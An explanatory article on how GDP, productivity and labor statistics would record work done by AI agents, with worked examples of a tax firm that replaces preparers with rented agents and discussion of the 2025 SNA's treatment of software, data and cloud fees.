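# How national accounts and labor statistics should count work done by AI agents

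## What do GDP, productivity and employment figures count?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments and central banks use it with employment and productivity figures to judge how an economy is doing. Most countries compile GDP under the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international set of rules. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest edition, the 2025 SNA, in March 2025. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a June 2025 resolution, welcomes the update for covering globalization and digitalization. According to the United Nations, the basic theoretical framework is unchanged from the 2008 edition.

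That framework took shape when people, helped by machines, did nearly all the work. AI agents, software systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, now do some of it. How they appear in the figures depends on definitions that long predate them.

### What counts as production

National accountants use a "production boundary" to define which activities can enter GDP. *Production account*, a 2024 draft chapter of the United Nations' System of National Accounts (SNA), defines production as an activity that uses labor, capital, and goods and services to make other goods and services, under the control and responsibility of an "institutional unit". An institutional unit is a household, company, government body or non-profit that can own assets and owe debts in its own right. Fish farming is production, but the growth of wild fish in international waters is not, because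 nobody manages them. The activity must also be one that somebody could do on another's behalf, which rules out eating, sleeping and exercising.

Cooking dinner at home passes that test, but national accountants exclude it, along with nearly all other services that households produce for themselves. The exceptions are the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves and the work of paid domestic staff. Goods are treated differently, so vegetables that a family grows and eats belong in GDP, though cooking them does not. Home cooking is left out partly because it has no market price and little effect on the rest of the economy. Another reason is the effect on labor statistics. If cooking and cleaning at home counted as production, everyone who did them would become self-employed, "making unemployment virtually impossible by definition", according to the United Nations' *Introduction*,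 the draft of the SNA's opening chapter. The *Introduction* calls the boundary a deliberate compromise.

As a result, work can enter or leave GDP without changing much. The United Nations' *Labour* (2024), another draft chapter, gives the example of households that stop paying a travel agency and arrange their trips themselves. The arranging still gets done, but it is no longer part of GDP. When parents start sending a child to kindergarten, childcare moves into GDP.

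### Three routes to GDP

In a tiny economy with no government and no foreign trade, a farm sells grain to a mill for $30,000, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $50,000, and the bakery sells bread to households for $100,000. Sales total $180,000, but that counts the grain three times, once as grain and again in the flour and the bread. Accountants avoid this duplication by using value added, which is a producer's output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services that it bought from other producers and used up.

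| | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Mill | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Bakery | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $180,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The production route to GDP adds up the value-added column and arrives at $100,000. The spending route ignores what businesses buy from one another to use up and counts only purchases by final users, here the households that bought $100,000 of bread. On the income route, $60,000 of wages and $40,000 of profit again make $100,000. The totals have to match, because every dollar spent on bread ends up as pay or profit somewhere between the field and the shop. (Real accounts also have taxes and subsidies on production, which the example leaves out.)

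In a modern economy the duplication is large. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, puts total US output in 2007 at $26.2 trillion and GDP at $14.5 trillion. The three routes never quite agree in practice, since each relies on different surveys and tax records. The BEA publishes the gap between the spending and income measures as a "statistical discrepancy", along with an average of the two. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, reconciles all three once a year into a single set of estimates.

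Households eat the bread, so it is final consumption. Suppose a workshop builds an oven and sells it to the bakery for $20,000. Unlike flour, the oven is not used up in baking, and the bakery will use it for years. The BEA classes produced assets that are used in production for more than a year as fixed assets, and buying one is investment, which is a final use. GDP therefore rises to $120,000, with $100,000 of consumption and $20,000 of investment, while the bakery's value added stays at $50,000.

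If the workshop had kept the oven and rented it to the bakery for $2,000 a year, the rent would be an intermediate input. The bakery's value added would fall to $48,000, and the $2,000 would count in the workshop's value added instead. The oven would still count as investment, but by the workshop. The ONS similarly treats a software license that runs for more than a year as investment and a shorter one as an intermediate input.

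GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on equipment such as an oven. Net domestic product does, and the United Nations draft of the opening chapter calls the net figure conceptually superior, although headlines and policy still use the gross one. The gap between the two can grow large when assets go out of date quickly.

### Nominal and real

Leaving the oven aside, if households spend $110,000 on bread the next year, nominal GDP, which values output at that year's prices, grows by 10%. But if the price of a loaf rises from $5.00 to $5.50, households buy 20,000 loaves in both years, so real GDP, also called the volume of GDP, does not change.

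Statisticians convert nominal GDP to real GDP by dividing by a price index, called the deflator. If bread prices rose 10%, $110,000 of bread at this year's prices is worth $110,000 divided by 1.10, or $100,000, at last year's prices. The calculation is simple for one product. But with millions of products and a changing mix, no one can observe a single overall change in quantity or price, as the BEA handbook points out, and the result depends partly on the formula used.

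Changes in quality complicate the calculation. If the $5.50 loaf is also 10% heavier, bread has not become more expensive, and real output is up by the full 10%. The BEA treats better quality as more quantity and builds price indexes that adjust for it. A loaf's weight is easy to measure, but it is much harder to say how much better this year's legal advice is than last year's. If an error in this adjustment makes the deflator rise one percentage point too fast, measured real growth will be about one point too low.

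### Hours, productivity and the labor share

If everyone in the bread economy earns $15 an hour, the wage bill of $60,000 pays for 4,000 hours of work. Labor productivity, the volume of output per hour worked or per worker, is then $25 an hour. The labor share, the part of value added that goes to people for their work, is 60%.

That calculation counts only the hours people work, so an oven that runs all night adds none. The United Nations draft on labor defines labor input as the people who take part in production, whether employees or self-employed, and a job as a set of tasks that one person performs for one institutional unit. Official employment figures also count people. For productivity, the draft favors hours actually worked, which include training and time spent waiting because a machine is broken, but exclude holidays, sick leave and commuting.

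Machines enter productivity statistics through their capital services, the flow of productive use that an asset gives in a period, which statisticians value at what the asset would cost to rent. If the bakery makes 10% more bread with the same staff hours, its labor productivity rises by 10% whatever the cause. Some of that gain comes from extra capital if the owner installed a second oven, but none of it does if the staff just found a better order for their tasks. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth separates the two cases because it is the output growth left over after statisticians account for growth in all the inputs they measure. It therefore also includes their measurement errors. If they miss an input altogether, they overstate TFP growth.

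### What an AI agent is, and how people pay for one

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a 2026 OECD working paper, compares existing definitions and identifies the features that recur most often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, repeating until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots) inside a program that lets it plan, check outcomes, and use tools such as a web browser or a company's accounting system.

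A chatbot answers a question about an overdue invoice with text, while an agent can look up the invoice, check it against the bank statement and send the customer a reminder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, sets a workable threshold by requiring that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. Many products are close to this threshold, but for national accounts its exact position matters less than who pays whom, and for what.

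Many users pay a fixed subscription fee per month or per seat. Others pay by the token, the word fragment in which AI models read and write, so their bill rises with the amount of work. Some firms build their own agents, sometimes with a model that anyone can download for free, and pay for programmers' salaries and computing power. Some agents are free to the user, usually because the vendor hopes to sell a paid version or earns money from advertising.

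The national accounts treat AI software differently depending on who makes it and how users pay for it. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) count the $25 a software company pays for three months' use of an AI code generator as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour. They count AI software that a company develops for its own use as investment. According to the United Nations draft on production, households end up paying for "free" services through the prices of advertised or companion products, so in principle GDP misses nothing if accountants capture the revenue of the whole bundle. Software that unpaid volunteers write falls outside the production boundary.

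An AI agent cannot own assets or owe debts, so it is not an institutional unit. National accounts attribute any of its work that counts as production to the firm or person who runs it.

That is how a task can move from a payroll to a software bill. A bookkeeper works 400 of the bakery's 2,000 staff hours for $6,000 a year, and that wage is part of the bakery's value added. If the bakery lets the bookkeeper go and pays an outside bookkeeping firm $6,000, the fee becomes an intermediate input and the bakery's value added falls to $44,000. If the firm buys no inputs and pays out the whole fee as wages for the same 400 hours, its value added rises by $6,000. GDP, total hours and total wages don't change, but the work is now counted in a different industry.

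Moving other items between pay and purchases does change GDP, as the United Nations draft on production notes, even though the employer's cost is the same. Ordinary clothes that the bakery gives its staff count as pay in kind, and so as household consumption, while overalls for the bakehouse count as an intermediate input.

A subscription to a bookkeeping agent goes on the same line of the bakery's books as the outside firm's invoice. But the fee now pays for very little human work, may be a small fraction of $6,000, and counts as an import if the vendor is abroad, as it may well be. The 2025 SNA recognizes AI as a distinct asset, but Coyle and Poquiz (2025) warn in *Making AI Count* that valuing AI investments, inputs and outputs remains difficult. If an agent keeps the books for a few hundred dollars, has the economy produced less bookkeeping than it did for $6,000? Should the agent's work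 be recorded as labor, like the bookkeeper's hours, or as capital, like the oven? What happens to GDP when a household gives up its accountant and has an agent do the taxes at home? If bread per hour worked goes up because 400 hours have dropped out of the count, who or what has become more productive?

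## Where does an AI agent's work appear in GDP?

An AI agent draws no salary, so an accountant has to trace its work in GDP through what a firm pays for the agent, what customers pay the firm, and who keeps the difference. In a January 2025 paper, Highfill and colleagues at the BEA do this for three made-up transactions involving AI software. GDP is $100 in all three, but the money takes a different path in each.

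### Software sold, built in-house, or written with AI

Suppose a telecommunications company pays a software design company $100 for a customer service application with AI built in. The designer spends $20 of that on rent, electricity, repairs and similar inputs. It therefore adds $80 of value, and its suppliers add the other $20. On the spending side of GDP, the whole $100 is investment.

If the telecom company builds the application itself with its existing staff and equipment, no one makes a $100 purchase, but the BEA still counts $100 of investment, split into $50 of research and development and $50 of software. The company's output rises by $100. Its costs stay the same because the engineers' salaries were already in its wage bill, so all $100 goes into its operating surplus, which is roughly value added minus wages.

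Renting a tool from another company is closer to how most firms would use an agent. A design company rents an AI code generator for $25 and uses it to write a custom application that it sells for $100. The code generator is an intermediate input, so total output is $125 but GDP is only the $100 that the customer pays.

| | Sold for $100 | Built in-house | Written with a $25 code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
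| Total output | $120 | $100 | $125 |
| Intermediate inputs | $20 | $0 | $25 |
| Wages | $60 | $0 | $75 |
| Operating surplus | $40 | $100 | $25 |
| Investment | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| GDP | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Highfill and colleagues warn against using the code generator's $25 fee to measure how much of the application it produced. The fee is only what the tool cost, and the designer may have gained far more than that in saved time. Any such gain is part of the designer's own surplus, which is $20 here, mixed with everything else that affects profit.

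The BEA economists deliberately leave out AI's effects on employment and productivity. That is reasonable for a first pass, but a firm may rent agents specifically to employ fewer people, and in that case the omitted effects are most of what matters.

### A tax firm replaces six of its ten preparers

A hypothetical tax-preparation firm does 5,000 household tax returns a year at $200 each, for sales of $1 million. It pays ten preparers $80,000 each and keeps the remaining $200,000. For simplicity, the firm buys nothing from other businesses, so the production, spending and income approaches to GDP all give $1 million.

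The firm then lets six preparers go and rents AI agents for $60,000 a year. The four who stay check the agents' work and handle the difficult clients, and the firm still does 5,000 returns. Its wage bill falls by $480,000, to $320,000, so it saves $420,000 after the agents' fee. The effect on GDP depends on where that fee goes and whether the firm keeps the saving.

| Thousands of dollars | Before agents | Domestic provider, price stays $200 | Foreign provider, price stays $200 | Domestic provider, price falls to $116 |
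|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production: tax firm's value added | 1,000 | 940 | 940 | 520 |
| Production: provider's value added | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Spending: household consumption | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 580 |
| Spending: minus imports | 0 | 0 | −60 | 0 |
| Income: preparers' wages | 800 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Income: tax firm's surplus | 200 | 620 | 620 | 200 |
| Income: provider's wages and profit | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
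| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 580 |

With a domestic provider and an unchanged price, GDP stays at $1 million even though six people have lost their jobs. The tax firm's value added falls to $940,000, because the rent it pays the provider is an intermediate input, and the provider's value added makes up the other $60,000. The distribution of income does change. The $480,000 that used to be wages becomes $420,000 of extra surplus for the firm and $60,000 of income for the provider.

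Competition could instead force the firm to pass the whole saving on to its customers. Sales would then fall to $580,000, or $116 a return, and the firm's surplus would go back to $200,000. Nominal GDP would drop by 42% even though households got as many returns as before. If the price index followed the price of a return, the statistics would show cheaper tax preparation rather than less of it. A real firm would probably keep part of the saving, so nominal GDP would be somewhere between the two cases.

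A public office that helps people with their taxes for free has no such range, because it earns no revenue and statisticians value its output at what it costs to provide. If an office with the same ten preparers made the same switch, its measured output would fall immediately from $800,000 to $380,000, because it has no price that could stay the same and no surplus that could absorb the saving.

### Which assumptions matter

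These results depend most on the assumption that the six preparers produce nothing after they leave, which may be true for some months. But if each of them finds a job that adds $80,000 of value, GDP is $480,000 higher in all three scenarios with agents. It reaches $1.48 million if the tax firm has kept its price and a domestic provider supplies the agents. Even if the firm passed on the whole saving, GDP would be $1.06 million, slightly more than at the start, because all the original people earn what they earned before and the provider earns another $60,000.

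The accounting rules alone don't determine whether nominal GDP falls by 42% or rises by 6% after the price cut. The outcome also depends on the job market and on demand for what the former preparers now make. Households have $420,000 left over from cheaper returns, which they could spend or save. Lower prices might also bring in customers who used to do their own taxes. At $116 each, the firm would need to sell about 8,600 returns to get its sales back to $1 million.

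The assumption that the provider has no inputs affects GDP only if some of those inputs are imported. Real providers pay for computing power, and many build their agents on another company's model. If the provider spends $40,000 with domestic suppliers, its value added falls to $20,000, theirs rises by $40,000, and GDP does not change. If the $40,000 goes to a foreign model developer, GDP falls to $960,000 in the unchanged-price scenario, even though a domestic company bills the tax firm.

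Where the value appears also depends on who runs the agents. The ONS points out that a business with its own data center earns no separate income from it but should have lower costs, and so higher value added, than one that pays an outside operator. If the tax firm ran its own agents and bought nothing in, the whole $1 million would count as value added in tax preparation, with none in software or data services, even though the agents would do the same work.

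### Why the agents' share is hard to see

The $60,000 rent accounts for $12 of the price of each $200 return. GDP includes that $12 once, as part of what households spend on tax preparation. If a household rented an agent for itself, the fee would count directly as final consumption. If a tax firm in another country rented one, the fee would be an export, also a final use. But when a domestic business pays a fee for short-term use, GDP includes it only as part of the price of whatever the business sells.

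Firms use most AI output to produce other goods and services, according to Korinek and McKelvey (2026) in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They roughly estimate that US revenue from AI services was $164 billion in 2025, by adding a 50% markup to the estimated cost of the computing power that runs the models. They write that AI production mostly "nets out" of final GDP. GDP still includes agents' paid work, but as part of the value of the tax returns, insurance policies and other products that firms sell with the agents' help.

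Agents can also be several steps away from a final buyer. If the tax firm's customers were small businesses instead of households, the returns would be intermediate inputs. A price cut from $200 to $116 would then add $420,000 to the customers' surplus, and GDP would not change until they lowered their own prices. When the customers are households, the same price cut reduces nominal GDP by $420,000.

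National accountants track what industries buy from each other in supply and use tables, which list the products each industry makes and buys. In principle, these tables could have a separate entry for the tax-preparation industry's spending on agents. But while the US tables separate three types of powered saw blade for woodworking, as of April 2026 they had no product category solely for AI, according to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The tax firm's $60,000 would go into a broader category, along with its ordinary software.

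The category in which an AI agent's work appears would depend on the vendor. Korinek and McKelvey find AI spending under data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services, among dozens of other categories. Ownership can also change the category, because the ONS classifies a business by its main activity. A property company that owns data centers, for example, may count as real estate.

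Better categories would not help much without better data to fill them. Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies do not currently collect information on which AI services firms buy. Surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, and the tax firm would answer yes whether it spent $60 or $60,000. Businesses also get some AI for free or bundled with other products, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) mention in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. If the tax firm's usual software came with a capable agent next year at the same subscription price, the firm could replace its preparers without any new transaction for statisticians to record. Highfill and Samuels also have trouble telling AI producers from AI users, since the main producers sell other products too.

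One remedy in Brookings' *Counting AI* is for the BEA to create a separate category for AI services in its industry accounts and to estimate the value of the AI that firms build for themselves. This would be useful because it would show which industries are buying agents and how quickly their spending is growing, but it would not show how much work the agents do. The tax firm's entry would be $60,000, an eighth of the wages the agents replaced, and it would shrink if agents became cheaper, even if they took over more of the returns.

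Coyle and Poquiz argue that if statisticians had compiled such tables during the Industrial Revolution, they would have seen more steam engines going into the textile industry and more cotton coming out. But to see work move from homes into factories, they would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, the clearest sign of what happened at the tax firm is on its payroll, which went from ten preparers to four.

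### When the provider is abroad

If the tax firm rents its agents from a foreign company, GDP is $940,000. Households still spend $1 million on tax returns, but $60,000 of that pays for work that another country counts in its own GDP, so accountants subtract it as an import. If the firm had instead sent the six preparers' work to human preparers abroad for, say, $300,000, GDP would have fallen to $700,000. Because agents are much cheaper, most of the money stays in the country as profit.

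Whether the fee is an import depends on where the vendor is resident, not on its nationality. The IMF's *Services Account*, a draft chapter of its balance of payments manual, describes trade in services as taking place between a resident and a nonresident. A foreign company's local subsidiary is a resident. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a draft for global consultation that also mentions AI computing services, illustrates the difference. A customer who pays a provider in another country imports computer services, but one who pays the provider's local subsidiary, which runs data centers in the customer's country, does not. If the subsidiary later sends its profits to the foreign parent, compilers record a dividend, which does not affect GDP.

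For the tax firm, $60,000 of GDP can depend on which of the vendor's companies provides the service, even if the agents, the price, and the owners who ultimately collect the profit are the same.

The company that sends the bill may also be in a different country from the servers. Suppose the vendor's headquarters in Ireland charges the tax firm $60,000 and passes $36,000 to a Swedish subsidiary that does the computing. The working group's ideal treatment would credit Sweden with the full $60,000 of exports and then record a $24,000 dividend from Sweden to Ireland. If compilers instead follow the payments, they record $36,000 of exports for Sweden and $24,000 of GDP for Ireland. The tax firm's country imports $60,000 under either treatment.

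The working group chooses following the payments as the practical method. The ideal treatment requires compilers to know where the computing happens, which changes so often that even the providers cannot easily tell. Adjusting for location could also make the figures worse if one country did it and its trading partner did not. The drawback of following the payments is that some GDP is credited to the country that issues the invoices. The draft mentions billing centers in Luxembourg that handle invoices for cloud providers with no headquarters or cloud-related intellectual property there.

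Coyle and Poquiz raise the same difficulty for AI systems, whose data centers may be in several countries at once. The ONS has not resolved it either. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, lists residency and economic ownership among the open problems.

Compilers also have to know about an import before they can subtract it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes imports of chips and servers as offsetting part of the AI investment boom, and those goods pass through customs. A small firm's online subscription to a foreign agent service is probably easier to miss. If compilers miss it, the spending route gives $1 million because no import is subtracted, while the income route still gives $940,000 because the tax firm's books show the fee as a cost. The gap between the two measures could widen as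 such purchases grow.

Surveys could fill some of the gap. The UK government's *AI Sector Study 2026 Datasheet* (2026) includes a question about the approximate total value of the AI products and services a firm imported in its last financial year. But the survey covers the AI sector, so it would not include a tax-preparation firm that rents foreign agents.

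## Is spending on AI agents investment or a running cost?

The tax firm in the previous section rented its agents for $60,000 a year, which counted as an intermediate input. Suppose it instead pays the same domestic provider $60,000 for a one-year license. Under the 2025 SNA that license is an asset, so buying it is investment. The tax firm then has no intermediate inputs, and its value added is $1 million rather than $940,000. The provider still adds $60,000, so GDP is $1.06 million instead of $1 million, although the agents do the same work. With a foreign provider, GDP would be $1 million instead of $940,000, because the new investment offsets the import.

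The gain disappears in net domestic product, which subtracts the wear on assets. A one-year license bought in January is worth nothing by the end of December, so accountants subtract the whole $60,000 and get back to $1 million. If the firm instead paid $180,000 up front for a three-year license, GDP would be $180,000 higher in the first year and no higher in the next two. The firm would end the first year with an asset worth $120,000, assuming the license loses value evenly. Productivity statisticians need that figure because they calculate capital services from the stock of assets, which excludes running costs.

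### Licenses, subscriptions and servers

Like the ONS, the 2025 SNA uses the length of a software license to decide whether it is investment or a running cost. But according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, the SNA also counts a license of exactly one year as investment, because compilers can rarely tell one-year licenses from longer ones in their data, and many one-year licenses renew automatically.

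Contracts for agents often combine a subscription with usage charges. Guidance note DZ.7, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, applies the older software rules to AI. Under those rules, regular payments without a long-term contract buy a service. When a firm makes a large first payment and smaller ones in later years, the first is investment and the rest are running costs, provided the firm also takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. If the tax firm paid $24,000 for an annual plan and $36,000 for the tokens its agents used, accountants would probably record $24,000 of investment, and GDP would be $1.024 million.

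Agents that run on the vendor's computers are also a form of cloud computing. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a consultation draft of the SNA's new chapter on digitalization, defines cloud computing as computing, storage, software and related services that customers reach over a network, on demand and with metered use. According to the draft, businesses will mainly use these services as intermediate inputs. But if a customer has a long-term contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk, the contract is a financial lease, and the server is the customer's investment even though it sits in someone else's data center. A tax firm that ran a free model on such a server would be investing in equipment, while a firm that paid a vendor per token to use the same model would have only a running cost.

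Compilers often can't see whether a firm's contract is short or long, and the GDP of the tax firm's economy depends on that difference. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed member states about cloud computing in September 2025, and only about half of them replied. According to the working group, those that did had difficulty telling short contracts from long ones.

### Why AI counts as a kind of software

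The 2008 SNA does not mention AI, so DZ.7 begins by comparing the definitions that the OECD and national agencies use. Most describe a system that performs cognitive tasks with some autonomy. The working group therefore concludes that AI is an intellectual property product, a class of assets that also includes software, research and development, and original films.

The 2008 definition fits AI systems imperfectly because it covers knowledge that developers can sell or use, whereas an AI system also applies knowledge to perform tasks. The working group writes that the definition describes the result of intellect "rather than something that is intellectual". The note therefore proposes widening the definition to include the creation of AI systems.

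AI is essentially a set of programs, so the existing software class already covers it. An AI system may also include data and hardware, but software controls the system. The UN draft follows advice to make AI visible within the software class rather than create a new kind of asset. It names the class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item, a line showing how much of the software total is AI. A machine with built-in AI, such as a self-driving tractor, counts entirely as equipment.

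Training data caused more difficulty because accountants could easily count its cost twice. A company that sells an AI system sets a price that covers the cost of its training data, so it would be logical to include that cost when valuing a system that a firm builds for itself. But the 2025 SNA also counts data as an asset, so DZ.7 records training data there and leaves it out of the in-house system. The working group acknowledges that a firm's own AI may then have a lower recorded value than the same system on the market. The UN draft softens the rule by letting accountants include a database that a developer creates solely to make one AI program and cannot reuse.

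Highfill and colleagues at the BEA give AI no line of its own and split their in-house application between software and research. The 2025 SNA shows AI as an "of which" line under software. The two approaches differ less than it might seem, because an "of which" line adds nothing to total investment. The line that Coyle and Poquiz call a distinct asset relabels spending that was already in the software figures. The BEA example points to a weakness in that line, because if half the cost of an AI system is research, a line under software shows at most the other half.

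The AI line would also exclude the tax firm's monthly subscription, which counts as a service, and the vendor's servers, which count as equipment. It would mainly cover what companies spend on building AI systems and on long licenses. If a country's firms paid by the month and the vendors were abroad, its recorded AI investment could be tiny even with agents at work in most of its offices.

### What a firm's own system is worth

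A system that a firm builds for itself usually has no market price, so accountants value it by the sum of its costs. The 2025 SNA does the same for data. According to the UN draft, data is an asset if someone produces it by observing the world and recording, organizing and storing the results digitally, and if it brings an economic benefit when used in production. Data that is useful for more than a year is a fixed asset. The browsing records that advertisers use often go out of date sooner, and accountants should treat those records as an intermediate input when they can separate them from longer-lived data.

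Records that a firm creates as a by-product of its work don't count as assets. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper (Santiago Calderón, 2026), gives the example of payroll records, which a firm creates to pay its staff. They become an asset only if the firm deliberately keeps or organizes them for another use. Similarly, the tax firm's client files are a by-product of preparing returns until the firm organizes them to train an agent of its own.

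Nobody can survey every firm about what it spends on making data, so Santiago Calderón estimates investment from payrolls:

Investment = α × the sum over occupations of (τ × W × E)

E is the number of employees in an occupation, W is their average annual wage, and τ is the share of their time that goes into producing data and databases. The factor α scales this labor cost up to cover other costs, such as equipment and purchased services.

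The method estimates τ for each occupation from the share of job advertisements that ask for relevant skills. It rounds this share to the nearest 5%, sets anything below 10% to zero, and caps it at 90%. It then excludes research, which the accounts already treat as investment. If an occupation's share is 40% but a fifth of its members mainly do research, the share becomes 32%. For α, the method uses the ratio of output to pay in data processing and computer programming.

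Suppose an insurer employs ten database specialists at $100,000 each, with a τ of 32% and an α of 2. The formula counts $320,000 of labor cost and estimates investment at $640,000. If agents take over the work of five specialists and the insurer produces as much data as before, the estimate falls to $320,000. Some of that fall may be correct, because the data probably did become cheaper to make. But the formula doesn't measure what this insurer pays for agents. Any correction has to come through α, which rises only when the two computing industries replace staff too. The formula will underestimate insurers' investment if they automate this work faster than those industries do, and overestimate it if they automate more slowly.

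The BEA values in-house software in a similar way, so the same problem would affect agents that firms build with the help of other agents.

An asset's cost is also a poor guide to how long it will last or how its value will change. Most fixed assets deteriorate, but the UN draft notes that an AI program may improve with use and so last longer. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that old data can gain value when better models can learn more from it, although it cost no more to collect. The data could also lose value if a competitor learned to generate equivalent data cheaply.

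According to a United Nations background paper, the treatment of data is one of the few changes in the new standard that may affect GDP significantly. In Santiago Calderón's experimental estimates, counting in-house data and databases as investment raises average annual US growth over 2002–2024 by 0.07 percentage points. This increase is small in any single year, but it comes entirely from reclassifying spending that firms had already made.

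### Rent for capital that the user does not own

Many firms get their agents through pay-per-use access, which none of these provisions for assets cover. In a preliminary draft from April 2026, Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio argue that such payments are in substance rent. Each time the tax firm has an agent prepare a return, it pays to use the vendor's capital, in this case a model and servers, for a few minutes, just as it would pay to lease a machine. The accounts record the model and servers as the vendor's investment and the fee as the firm's running cost.

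The draft sorts spending on AI into four kinds, which the tax firm might combine in a single year.

| Spending | Example at the tax firm | Usual record in the accounts | What Bontadini and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets built in-house | A programmer's salary while writing the firm's own agent | Investment | Investment |
| Services used up in production | Fees for agents that prepare this year's returns | Running cost | Rent for capital that the vendor owns |
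| Services used to build an asset | Cloud computing to adapt a model to the firm's files | Running cost | Part of the cost of the firm's own investment |
| Organizational change | Staff time spent redesigning how the firm checks returns | Running cost | Investment, outside the official definition of an asset |

The SNA already includes purchased inputs in the cost of an in-house asset, so statisticians don't need a new theory for services that help build one. They only have to identify those services. The BEA's factor α already accounts for them at an average firm, so the error there may be smaller than the draft implies. The error would be largest for a firm that spends heavily on computing and employs few programmers.

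The organizational costs of using agents are harder to classify. They are mostly ordinary wages, and only unofficial extended accounts try to measure them. But without the organizational work these wages pay for, a firm may get little from its agents.

For services used up in production, the draft proposes a shadow stock of capital, defined by

M = r × K

where M is the fee, r is the annual cost of using a dollar's worth of AI capital, and K is the capital that the firm effectively uses without owning it. Statisticians can observe M, at least in principle. They have to estimate r, which is the return that an owner would require, plus depreciation, plus the rate at which new AI capital is getting cheaper relative to other things. Falling prices raise r because an owner loses money by holding something that will cost less next year. (The draft's main formula subtracts the price fall, but the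 derivation in its footnote adds it.)

If the required return is 10%, depreciation is 30% and prices fall 20% a year, r is 0.60, and the tax firm's $60,000 fee corresponds to $60,000 ÷ 0.60 = $100,000 of capital. K would be about $67,000 if prices fell 50% a year, which makes r 0.90, and $150,000 if prices didn't fall. All three inputs are hard to observe, although a trial price index for AI by the same authors could help with the price decline. Part of the fee also pays for the vendor's electricity and staff, which are not capital. If that part were $15,000, K would drop to $75,000 in the first example. The draft treats only some cloud spending as rent for capital, but does not specify how much.

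Bontadini and colleagues put 2025 global revenue at $19 billion for AI applications, $20 billion for access to models, $6.4 billion for tools that connect the two, and $27 billion for AI in the cloud. Business customers would record most of this spending as a running cost. Sales of AI chips, at $180 billion, are clearly investment for the buyers. These figures are rough. Without the chips, they add up to less than half of Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for the US alone.

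### Errors that cancel out

If the fee is really rent for capital, the official accounts understate the capital income of firms that use agents and overstate that of firms that provide them. Suppose, for simplicity, the whole $60,000 is a return on the provider's capital.

| Thousands of dollars | Tax firm | Provider | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Capital income, official accounts | 620 | 60 | 680 |
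| Capital income, with the fee as rent | 680 | 0 | 680 |
| Value added, official accounts | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Value added, with the fee as rent | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Labor share, official accounts | 34% | 0% | 32% |
| Labor share, with the fee as rent | 32% | – | 32% |

The last column is the same either way, so the choice does not show up in national totals. But the official accounts would mislead someone trying to find out whether AI has spread beyond the technology industry, because they show the tax firm earning no income from AI capital. If the fee were counted as rent, the firm would have $60,000 of such income, or about 19 cents for each dollar of wages. Bontadini and colleagues want to use this ratio to track how quickly AI is replacing or assisting workers, but in the official accounts it is zero at a firm that has just replaced six of its ten preparers.

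"Error" may be the wrong word. If a bakery rents its oven, the accounts also credit the rent to the workshop that owns it, and few accountants would call that a mistake. Bontadini and colleagues accept that recording capital with its owner suits questions about ownership, but object that it doesn't suit questions about production, such as how much capital a tax preparer now works with. That seems right, but it is a reason to publish a second set of figures that records capital by user, not to change GDP.

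The cancellation works only when both firms are in the same country. If the provider is abroad, the official GDP of the tax firm's country is $940,000. Treating the fee as income from capital used at home would raise it to $1 million, and the offsetting error would be in another country's accounts. Bontadini and colleagues add that totals can be wrong even within one country when providers have market power. If $20,000 of the fee were profit that the provider earned only because it had few competitors, its surplus would be higher even though no more capital was in use. The share of national income going to capital would rise, which could easily be mistaken for automation.

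The draft's claim about total factor productivity (TFP) is weaker. Recording the fee as an intermediate input lowers the tax firm's value added, which by itself would make TFP look too low, but leaving out the shadow capital makes TFP look too high. Bontadini and colleagues expect the effect on value added to be larger while the use of agents is growing fast, so that measured TFP in the industries using AI is too low.

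But a simple case suggests that the two effects can cancel completely. Suppose the tax firm uses 10% more of the agents' work the next year, which costs $6,000 more and adds $6,000 of output at constant prices. If the fee is an intermediate input, the extra input offsets the extra output, so value added doesn't change and TFP growth is zero. If the fee is rent for capital, value added grows by 0.6%, but the extra capital accounts for all of that growth, so TFP growth is again zero. Any bias would have to come from somewhere else, most likely from a price index that misstates the volume of agents' work.

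The draft also tests the idea on US data for 1987 to 2024. Adding cloud payments to the capital income of industries outside software production noticeably raises digital capital's share of income there and narrows the gap with software producers. The payment data come from a market research firm and do not separate AI from ordinary storage and computing, so the result is better evidence that firms moved to the cloud than that they adopted agents.

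### When countries will switch

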